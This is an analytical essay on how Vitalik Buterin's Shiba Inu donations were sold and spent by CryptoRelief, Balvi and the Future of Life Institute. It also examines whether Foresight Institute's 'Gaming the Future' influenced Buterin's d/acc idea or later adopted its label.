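The creators of Shiba Inu, the joke cryptocurrency behind Buterin's windfall, sent him half of all the coins so they could use his name to promote it. Within months his half was worth more than $1 billion on paper. Buterin expected the bubble to burst and hurried to get rid of the coins. According to a news story that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted, he phoned his stepmother in Canada and asked her to find a 78-digit number in his closet and add it to another on a piece of paper in his backpack. The sum was presumably his private key, the secret number needed to move the coins, so a thief would have needed both numbers.

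Buterin exchanged some of the coins for ether, Ethereum's own currency, and gave that money to GiveWell and other causes. He divided the remaining coins equally between CryptoRelief and FLI, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*. On May 12, 2021, he said he had sent CryptoRelief more than 50 trillion Shiba Inu coins and some other tokens. *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021) put their value at $1.2 billion, more than foreign governments had sent.

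That figure is the number of coins multiplied by the latest price. But the latest price is what somebody just paid for a small number of coins, and a large sale pushes it down. Some exchanges on Ethereum trade from a shared pool of coins and dollars, and set the price so that the number of coins multiplied by the number of dollars stays the same. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 coins and $1,000, so that a coin costs about $1.

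| Coins sold | Face value | What the seller gets | Share of face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10 | $9.90 | 99% |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $500 | 50% |
| 9,000 | $9,000 | $900 | 10% |

In the last case, the pool ends up with 10,000 coins and $100, which still multiply to a million. A patient seller can get more, because new buyers may add money to the pool between sales.

Buterin knew the market was thin. He assumed FLI could sell its coins for only $10 million to $25 million, according to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?*. FLI sold them for about $500 million, at least twenty times what he had expected. He therefore did not intend to make FLI one of the richest organizations in AI safety, and the size of the gift is not evidence of how strongly he agreed with FLI.

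### CryptoRelief and Balvi

Sandeep Nailwal, a blockchain entrepreneur, had announced CryptoRelief on April 24, 2021, during India's second wave of Covid. Balaji Srinivasan, who spoke to Foresight's seminar group that year, also donated. By mid-October the fund had collected about $430 million from all its donors, so Buterin's tokens had probably brought in no more than 36 percent of their face value.

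CryptoRelief had spent $36 million of this, about 8 percent. It had arranged with UNICEF's India office to buy 160 million syringes, but the worst of the second wave was over, which made emergency money hard to spend well. This left a large sum for slower work. Part of it went to medical infrastructure in India and part to Balvi, which the story that MEXC reposted describes as Buterin's own research initiative.

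When Buterin wrote *My techno-optimism* two years later, he used both organizations as examples of biological defense. He also thanked volunteers from Balvi for feedback on a draft. Balvi's money had to go to particular vaccines, air filters and tests, and funding them gave Buterin practical knowledge of pandemics that few software developers had.

Buterin may have chosen these projects because he already believed in something like d/acc. Balvi required its projects to be open source from the beginning, so he held that part of the view by 2021. But the windfall gave him a reason to work out what decentralized defense against a disease would require, and biology became the most detailed part of the essay. Without the coins, he would probably have written much more about software.

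### What FLI received and where it went

ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a summary of the organization's tax filings, lists $670.5 million in contributions for 2021. FLI had received less than half a million dollars the year before, so almost all of this must have been Buterin's coins. A charity records the value of coins when it receives them and reports a loss if it sells them for less. FLI reported a $123.6 million loss on asset sales that year. If the whole loss came from the coins, they sold for about $547 million, or 82 percent of their recorded value, which is close to the figure Buterin gave.

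Buterin's coins brought FLI more than three times the roughly $160 million that the FTX Future Fund had committed to AI safety and other causes by September 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for the fund, and people from the effective altruism movement ran it until the exchange collapsed that November.

Before the gift, FLI had never spent more than $3 million in a year.

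| Year | Contributions | Spending, including grants | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $2.4 million |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $16.1 million | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $379.0 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $16.3 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $17.4 million | $5.1 million |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | $46.2 million | $4.3 million |

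The Future of Life Institute reported that it gave $372.7 million to charitable organizations in 2022 and lost $150.8 million on its investments, which together explain nearly all of the steep drop in its fortune that year. The two-page statement does not list the grant recipients.

The 2025 accounts suggest that much of Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) went to the Lightcone Foundation. FLI's *Financial Statements* show that the foundation provided $45.2 million, more than 99 percent of FLI's income that year. FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, is on the foundation's board. According to FLI's *Finances*, part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment, a fund that supports an organization over many years. FLI itself had only $4.3 million at the end of 2025, so a related organization probably holds most of the endowment, and the Lightcone Foundation is the obvious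 candidate. If so, Buterin's coins were still paying for most of FLI's work four years after he gave them away. The audited accounts do not confirm this because they do not identify the source of the Lightcone Foundation's money.

Buterin is FLI's largest donor by far, but FLI calls his contribution unconditional and says he has "no formal or informal role" in its decisions. It also refuses money from governments, large technology companies and AI developers.

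Aguirre, an officer of FLI, also had ties to Foresight. Duettmann and her co-authors thank him among the seminar speakers who helped shape *Gaming the Future*. He spoke to Foresight's group in 2021, the same year FLI received Buterin's coins. This links the two circles but does not show that he passed anything from Foresight to Buterin.

### Why Buterin distanced himself from FLI

On March 13, 2026, Buterin explained on X how he came to give FLI the coins and where he now disagrees with it. He said FLI had shown him a plan in 2021 that covered all the major existential risks, including biological, nuclear and AI risks, as well as promoting peace and helping people find out what is true. FLI had since turned mainly to cultural and political action. In March 2023, for example, it published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems.

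According to CryptoPotato, FLI justified the change by arguing that the situation was different from 2021 because advanced AI was approaching and somebody had to counter the lobbying budgets of the large AI companies. This argument is serious, since a charity that only develops better air filters cannot stop a company from defeating a safety law.

FLI's published spending does not show how far it has turned to politics. In 2025 it spent $5.8 million on media and outreach, about 13 percent of its total spending. Another 58 percent went to grants, which could have funded laboratory research or other people's campaigns.

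Buterin's main objection was to FLI's approach to biological risk. As he described it, FLI mostly wants AI models and the machines that make DNA to refuse dangerous requests. He considers this fragile because people can trick a model or retrain it. If 1,000 people tried to get dangerous instructions from an AI, and each had a 1 percent chance of getting around the restrictions, about ten would succeed. Clean air and fast vaccines would still protect people from whatever those ten released.

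But it is much easier to defend against ten attackers than against a thousand. The example supports having other defenses as well as restrictions, and Buterin himself objected to relying entirely on restrictions.

He also feared that this reliance could lead governments to ban open-source AI, which anyone can modify, if restrictions on AI models keep failing. They may then back a single trusted company and keep everyone else from catching up. This outcome would be the opposite of d/acc, and Buterin warned that such approaches "make the rest of the world your enemy".

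None of these steps is inevitable, though. A government could require DNA manufacturers to check their orders without banning an AI model. FLI does not appear to want one company to dominate either. It supported the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which includes a warning, quoted by Bitcoinist, about a "concentration of power resulting from AI". Buterin praised the declaration in the same post. He and FLI both see this danger but disagree about which measures would make it worse.

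Buterin's position also contains a tension. He wrote in March 2026 that large, well-funded political campaigns can produce solutions that are "authoritarian and fragile". Yet in his January 2025 sequel he was willing to let three international bodies shut down most of the world's AI hardware, which no one could arrange without an enormous political campaign. His best answer is that he would resort to this only if legal liability failed.

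FLI is therefore the clearest case of a recipient whose policy, at least as Buterin describes it, conflicts with d/acc. The gift did not make FLI adopt his views, and he had not tried to require that.

### What Buterin may have learned from FLI's plan

Ideas could have passed the other way, from FLI to its donor, Buterin. FLI presented its plan to him in 2021, more than two years before he proposed d/acc, and he liked it enough to donate half of his remaining coins. The evidence of contact between Buterin and FLI is stronger than any evidence connecting him with the Intelligent Cooperation program.

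The plan also resembles d/acc. Biological risk corresponds to Buterin's micro physical defense, and nuclear risk and peace to his macro physical defense. He described the work on truth as helping people know it "in adversarial contexts", which is close to his idea of info defense. His description omits cyber defense, the field he already knew best.

But he wrote this description in 2026, after years of using d/acc to organize his thinking, so he may have picked out the parts that fit. The original plan would be better evidence because FLI wrote it before the essay existed. It would be especially strong evidence if it separated attacks on computers from attacks on people's judgment, as Buterin later did. A list of biological, nuclear and AI risks would be weak evidence, since Bostrom had discussed all three in 2002 and people who worry about existential risk have listed them ever since.

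At most, FLI may have encouraged Buterin to treat these dangers as parts of one problem. Even that would not connect d/acc with Foresight's program, because FLI had its own staff, donors and plan.

### Protocol Labs and the Open Agency Architecture

Protocol Labs, Juan Benet's company, supported Foresight more directly by sponsoring its October 2022 workshop. Benet already admired *Gaming the Future*, and the other sponsor, Agoric, was Miller's own company. Both sponsors already agreed with Foresight, so their funding was a result of its ideas spreading rather than a cause.

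Protocol Labs also funded its own research. The physicist Evan Miyazono started its long-term research division, which gave $5 million in grants to university researchers working on networks, distributed systems and cryptography. He then created Network Goods, a team that looked for better ways to pay for things everyone benefits from. By his account, the team had up to 25 people, including contractors, and a budget of up to about $7 million a year.

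In two years the team launched several independent organizations. One of them developed hypercerts, digital certificates that record who did a piece of work for the public good. Donors can pay for a certificate after the work has proved useful. If a programmer spends a month fixing a free encryption tool, a funder who would have hesitated to fund the project in advance can reward her a year later, when thousands of people are using it. But she has to pay her rent in the meantime, so someone else may have to lend her the money and take the risk.

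Network Goods also supported David Dalrymple while he was developing the Open Agency Architecture, which Buterin mentioned in *My techno-optimism*. This AI proposal therefore had backing from a blockchain company, whose founder read the essay before it came out.

This is the best evidence that cryptocurrency money helped an idea about AI reach Buterin. Miyazono's account shows that Protocol Labs supported the proposal early, though Dalrymple might have written it without help. But there is no record that Benet or anyone else at the company told Buterin about it, and Dalrymple had published the idea online, where Buterin could have found it himself.

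Foresight had no documented part in this. Protocol Labs sponsored Foresight's workshop and supported Dalrymple at about the same time, but the shared funding does not show that either influenced the other.

Miyazono now runs Atlas Computing, a nonprofit that wants AI systems to prove that their outputs have certain properties. Dalrymple and the AI researcher Andrew Critch jointly suggested that he start it. For example, an AI could write the software for a hospital's drug pump and supply a mathematical proof that the pump can never exceed the dose a doctor has set. A short, well-tested program can check the proof, so the hospital does not have to trust the AI. But the proof covers only the specified property, so it would not protect a patient whose doctor typed in the wrong dose.

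Atlas's approach fits both *Gaming the Future* and d/acc, but older research best explains the common interest in proofs. In the book, Duettmann, Miller and Peterson rely on the same kind of proof for secure operating systems, and Critch's research appears in the chapter on AI. Buterin recommends formal verification. However, computer scientists have been proving things about programs for decades, and Miyazono got the suggestion from Dalrymple and Critch.

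These people continued to meet through Foresight. Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend Europe 2024* lists Benet, who spoke about neurotechnology and about fast grants, which give researchers an answer in days or weeks instead of months. It also lists Vincent Weisser, another reader of Buterin's draft, and people from the Hypercerts Foundation and FLI. The festival took place after the essay, so it cannot be the source of the essay's ideas.

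### Foresight's own grants and bounties

Foresight also gives AI safety grants with a focus on security and cryptography. Duettmann, Peterson and Miller announced the grants in their report on the July 2023 workshop. Duettmann later wrote that the updated *Gaming the Future* provides context for them.

The grants' focus closely matches the book, whose plans for AI depend on secure computers and cryptography. The book also calls for a mixture of research and entrepreneurship to test security methods in the real world, which such grants could fund. But the match is little evidence of influence between the two circles, because the people who announced the grants had written the book.

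Buterin's $40 million for secure hardware and systems, which CryptoPotato mentions, has much the same purpose. But he and Foresight's authors came to care about secure systems independently, so the shared purpose doesn't show that either followed the other.

Duettmann does not name the funders of Foresight's grants or give the amounts in her introduction to the book. American charities must publish their finances but usually not the names of their donors. The workshops had blockchain sponsors, but this does not show that the same companies fund the grants.

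The first edition of the book involved smaller sums. Each chapter had at least one challenge question for readers, and each week of the book club, Duettmann and colleagues turned one into a bounty on Gitcoin. Club members paid Foresight for a subscription, and "founding members", who paid the most, got a special printed edition.

The bounties put the book's principle into practice, since Foresight offered a reward and anyone was free to ignore it. Each bounty paid a set amount for a particular task. They did not use quadratic funding, which Buterin had helped invent, even though Gitcoin was the main platform for it. Because the bounties paid readers to improve the text, they gave Ethereum's developers a way to influence *Gaming the Future*, but they are not evidence that the book influenced Ethereum.

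A gift from Buterin to Foresight before November 2023 would be more important. FLI had to explain its plans to him before he gave it the coins, and Foresight might have done the same, which would have introduced him to the book's ideas. None of the reports on his windfall names Foresight as a recipient, but they do not list every cause he supported with money from the coins he sold. FLI's statement also does not name the recipients of the $372.7 million it gave away in 2022, so Foresight could have received some of that money without dealing with Buterin.

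## How Foresight took up the d/acc name after 2023

Within a year of Buterin's essay, people at Foresight were using his term. It appears in the introduction to a shortened *Gaming the Future*, in the titles of evening events and on the program of Foresight's own festival. These uses show what Foresight's authors thought their ideas had in common with Buterin's, and the new edition shows which parts of the older book they still wanted to emphasize. They can't show where Buterin got his ideas, because he and Foresight had both already published theirs.

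### Ten chapters become seven

On the new edition's front page, dated October 25, 2024, Duettmann wrote that people had encouraged her to share the book on LessWrong. She referred readers to *My techno-optimism* for the d/acc themes that the book shares, and did not claim that Buterin had taken them from her. She posted the chapters later, including the second, *2. Skim the Manual* (Duettmann, 2025), on January 2, 2025, three days before Buterin published his sequel.

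The first edition had ten chapters.

| First edition | 2024 edition |
|---|---|
| Three opening chapters | Preface; 1. Meet the Players: Value Diversity |
| 4. Skim the Manual | 2. Skim the Manual |
| 5. Improve Cooperation | 3. Improve Cooperation: Better Technologies |
| 6. Genetic Takeover: Cryptocommerce | No chapter of its own |
| 7. Defend Against Physical Threats | 4. Uphold Voluntarism: Physical Defense |
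| 8. Defend Against Cyber Threats | 5. Uphold Voluntarism: Digital Defense |
| 9. Welcome New Players | 6. Increase Intelligence: Welcome AI Players |
| 10. Iterate the Game | 7. Iterate the Game: Racing Where? |

Both editions have two chapters on defense and one on AI. The share of chapters on defense rose from 20 to 29 percent only because Duettmann and her co-authors cut other subjects. The chapter on physical defense is about as long as before and keeps most of its wording.

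Cryptocommerce lost the most prominence. Foresight Institute presented it in the blurb for the 2022 book club as the technology that lets people and AI systems cooperate securely. Duettmann still praises cryptocurrency and smart contracts in the 2024 summary, but mentions cryptocommerce only as a place where thieves weed out insecure software. The idea of a genetic takeover by secure systems moved into the chapter on digital defense.

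The last chapter changed in the same direction. Foresight Institute's *10. ITERATE THE GAME* lists the book's proposals as "a cryptocommerce architecture, a physical enforcement mechanism, and a property rights regime". The matching passage in the 2024 text keeps only the physical enforcement mechanism and says it is needed because of "powerful dual-use technologies". Defense therefore became more prominent in the book's summary of its proposals, although the number of chapters stayed the same.

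This can be explained without Buterin's essay. The 2024 summary is built around three questions: how civilization can cooperate better, how it can defend itself better, and how it can do both in light of AI. Duettmann had asked nearly the same questions at the October 2022 workshop, a year before the essay. LessWrong's readers are also much more interested in AI than in cryptocurrency, which is reason enough to shorten the material on blockchains. Cutting the cryptocommerce chapter also suggests that she was not revising the book mainly to please Buterin's followers, many of whom work on Ethereum.

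The text barely uses the new vocabulary. On the front page, "d/acc" and "defensive acceleration" do not appear outside Duettmann's introductory note, and the chapter on physical defense uses neither term. One small change fits the new label. The first edition described an enforcement mechanism that responds to illegal activity, while the second describes a defense mechanism that responds to dangerous activity. But two chapter titles already included "defend" in 2022, so the change is weak evidence of any influence from the label. Both versions of the physical defense chapter mention Buterin in a note about his bet that Donald Trump would lose the 2020 election.

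### Decentralized defense before the name

The d/acc label fit the book well. Foresight Institute's *7. DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS*, from the first edition, has a section headed "Decentralize Defense: Multipolar Active Shields", which starts from much the same two fears as d/acc. The first, called "small kills all", is that as technology gets cheaper, fewer people can do more damage, and someone may eventually be able to print a deadly protein at home. The second is that a world government set up to stop such people would be just as dangerous, because it would attract those who most want power, and even good leaders would be targets for extortion.

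Their answer is an updated version of Drexler's active shield. Sensors would watch for weapons but encrypt what they recorded, and people would see the data only if it met criteria agreed beforehand. Their comparison, borrowed from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, is to a bomb-sniffing dog, which reveals whether a bag contains explosives but nothing else about its contents.

They also cite the precedent of ThinThread, a prototype that William Binney worked on while he was a senior official at the US National Security Agency. It would have decrypted a person's data only after a judge found probable cause. The agency canceled it and eventually used a system without those protections. They present ThinThread as a first step worth trying again, but it is also evidence against their plan, because the engineering was promising and the agency still chose the system that restrained it less.

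Foresight's writers also use Ethereum as a model for a defense system. Any participant in a blockchain may be corrupt, but the rules still hold because the participants all check one another, and the writers want defense to work the same way. They applied Ethereum's design to physical defense in a book published before Ethereum's co-founder published his essay on defense. The two bodies of work are connected through Ethereum's influence on Foresight.

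The chapter is mostly about weapons and monitoring, but it spends a few sentences on pandemic defense, which became Buterin's specialty. It recommends the writer Robert Reid's idea that scientists around the world should share open-source "weather maps" of dangerous pathogens. This is close to Buterin's interest in detecting epidemics early.

The d/acc label fits the chapter's aims better than its methods. The authors expect that people could one day make serious weapons in a small building, so homes might no longer be fully private. They say everyone should be "aghast" at this much surveillance, and admit a "great fear" that the shield could itself become a permanent military takeover. Buterin's preferred defenses, such as clean air and vaccines, require far less surveillance. Duettmann was right that the book explores d/acc's themes in depth, but it includes some proposals that Buterin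 would probably reject.

### Foresight's salons

Foresight also used the name for at least two evening events. One was the *Def/Acc Salon* at Newspeak House in London, to which Foresight invited people jointly with AI Governance Talks, a group for people working on the governance of advanced AI. The invitation describes defensive acceleration as "a strategy introduced by Vitalik Buterin" and includes the question of which technologies are most vital to develop. It does not mention *Gaming the Future*.

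In San Francisco, Duettmann and Lisa Thiergart hosted *d/acc: AI Security Salon* with help from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team. The speakers came from Palisade Research, the RAND Corporation, FAR AI and the Long Term Future Fund, which study AI risks or fund such work. None came from a blockchain company. The subject was not new to Foresight, which had held workshops on AI and computer security since 2022 without calling them d/acc. The hosts again credited Buterin with introducing the strategy.

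These invitations are the best evidence of how Foresight saw its relationship to d/acc at the time. If Foresight had believed it invented d/acc, the invitations would have been an obvious place to say so.

### The d/acc days

Buterin's community held a full day of talks at Ethereum's Devcon conference in November 2024. Devcon's *d/acc Discovery Day* lists the organizers as Buterin, Vincent Weisser, "Tim" and "Juan". "Juan" is probably Juan Benet, who was also listed as a speaker. Weisser and Benet had both read the draft of *My techno-optimism* and had ties to Foresight, but the announcement does not mention the institute.

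Buterin opened the day with a ten-minute talk, recorded as *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin, 2024), and took part in the half-hour *d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024). Robin Hanson had long-standing ties to Foresight, but he and Buterin had been in touch about futarchy for ten years, so they did not need Foresight to introduce them.

In his sequel, *d/acc*, Buterin called this day the "first significant d/acc event". That description excludes Foresight's 2022 and 2023 workshops, although they covered several of the same subjects. He may have been counting only events that used the name. Even so, the remark would be surprising from someone who regarded those workshops as the start of the movement.

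The Devcon program moved closer to Foresight's interests in one respect, by adding neurotechnology and longevity to the original essay's four fields of defense. Foresight gives grants in both areas, but there are again more direct explanations than its influence. Benet was there to talk about neurotechnology, and Buterin had recommended brain-computer interfaces in 2023.

Foresight appeared under its own name at the next gathering, at the University of California, Berkeley, on March 13, 2025. The agenda in cryptoevents.global's *d/acc day @ UC Berkeley* (2025) lists a ten-minute morning slot for Duettmann, twenty minutes after Buterin's opening talk, titled "d/acc x Foresight, catalysing the future". Weisser and Benet were due to speak in the afternoon. Companies often put an "x" between two names to announce a joint product, so the title suggests a partnership rather than that either side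 came from the other.

The organizers seem to have seen it that way too. They call d/acc Buterin's vision and say the day is for "expanding the movement and forging alliances" (ETHSF 2025, *d/acc day @ UC Berkeley*, 2025). Their co-host was Berkeley RDI, a university center that works on decentralized AI and blockchains. The published descriptions don't credit the book, though Duettmann may have described its history in her talk and Buterin may have acknowledged it on stage.

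Foresight held its own d/acc session in 2025. Its profile of Duettmann lists a recording called "D/ACC @ Vision Weekend 2025, Puerto Rico". For the 2026 festival in Puerto Rico, the profile lists her talk on "AI Nodes" and nothing under the d/acc name.

Foresight did not become a regular participant in the d/acc days either. The agenda for the Buenos Aires event on November 19, 2025 (d/acc Day, 2025) lists nobody from Foresight, and it doesn't list Benet, Weisser or Hanson. The Miller on the program is Andrew Miller of Flashbots, not Mark Miller. Much of the day was about secure hardware and private computation, with other talks on indoor air, long Covid and farming. Buterin was still arguing for d/acc in public in April 2026, but Foresight is not known to have taken part in any d/acc day that year.

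### Entrepreneur First as a comparison

Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator that helps people find co-founders and start businesses, also took up the idea from Buterin's essay and acknowledged the source. Its co-founder Matt Clifford, who had co-led the first international AI Safety Summit in Britain in 2023, called building better defensive technology "one of the most important ideas in the world today". According to 80,000 Hours, the incubator then launched a program for defensive companies, inspired by the essay.

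The program paid participants' living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for partners and ideas. In return, Entrepreneur First got an option to invest $250,000 in each company. It then spent another 12 weeks preparing the founders to raise money. This is the kind of documented link needed to support a conclusion of inheritance.

Rob Wiblin described the program at the start of his 2024 interview with Buterin but did not mention Foresight. Foresight could still have had a small role, since a short podcast announcement would probably leave out minor advisers. The incubator's own post, "Introducing def/acc at EF", is the place to check.

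Entrepreneur First, which has an office in London, spelled the name "def/acc", and Foresight used the same spelling in the title of its London salon. That spelling is the only distinctive detail the two organizations share. Foresight may have picked it up from the incubator or from other people in the city. If it came from the incubator, the name went from Buterin's essay to a startup program and then to Foresight, whose book is older than the essay.

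Existing organizations had good reason to want the label. Wiblin thought *My techno-optimism* might be the only thing that both Marc Andreessen and the account "AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes" had ever shared approvingly. A group that called its work d/acc could hope that both people who wanted faster AI and people who feared it would listen. Entrepreneur First's program began after Buterin's essay, so people are unlikely to think it inspired him. But Foresight had decades of earlier work, so its use of the label made the order of events much easier to misread.

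### How a later label changes the apparent history

*Gaming the Future* first appeared in 2022, a year before Buterin's essay, but its opening reference to d/acc comes from the introduction to the second edition, published online. Readers who see that reference and the lead author's talk, "d/acc x Foresight", alongside the 2022 date could wrongly conclude that a d/acc book predated Buterin's essay and that he must have built on it.

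The revised text could mislead her further, because cryptocommerce and property rights are less prominent in it, which makes the 2024 edition look more like Buterin's essay than the 2022 edition did. Foresight's current page for the printed book, by Duettmann and her co-authors, also uses the three questions about cooperation, defense and AI. A buyer of the original 182-page book therefore sees the newer summary instead of the blurb that centered on cryptocommerce. Duettmann and her co-authors probably just wanted a clearer description, but anyone testing for influence has to go back to the older wording.

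Joint events can be weaker evidence of influence than they seem. Suppose Duettmann had a 60 percent chance of appearing on the Berkeley program if her book had influenced Buterin, and a 50 percent chance if it had not, since she runs a nearby institute with similar interests. Her appearance would then multiply the odds of influence by only 1.2. Each further event would multiply them by less, because one invitation tends to lead to the next.

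Buterin's side also linked the name to earlier ideas and work. Buterin connected d/acc to John Stuart Mill and Stewart Brand only in 2025, and Jason Crawford, another speaker on the Berkeley program, called his talk "d/acc: The first 150 years" when the name was less than sixteen months old. Readers can easily overlook the gap between Foresight's book and Buterin's essay because it is much shorter than 150 years.

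Foresight's authors began discussing decentralized defense before the d/acc name existed and adopted the name later. Duettmann did not mislead readers by adopting it, since she said that the LessWrong text was an update and pointed them to Buterin's essay. The label also helped people interested in d/acc find Foresight's longer discussion of the subject.
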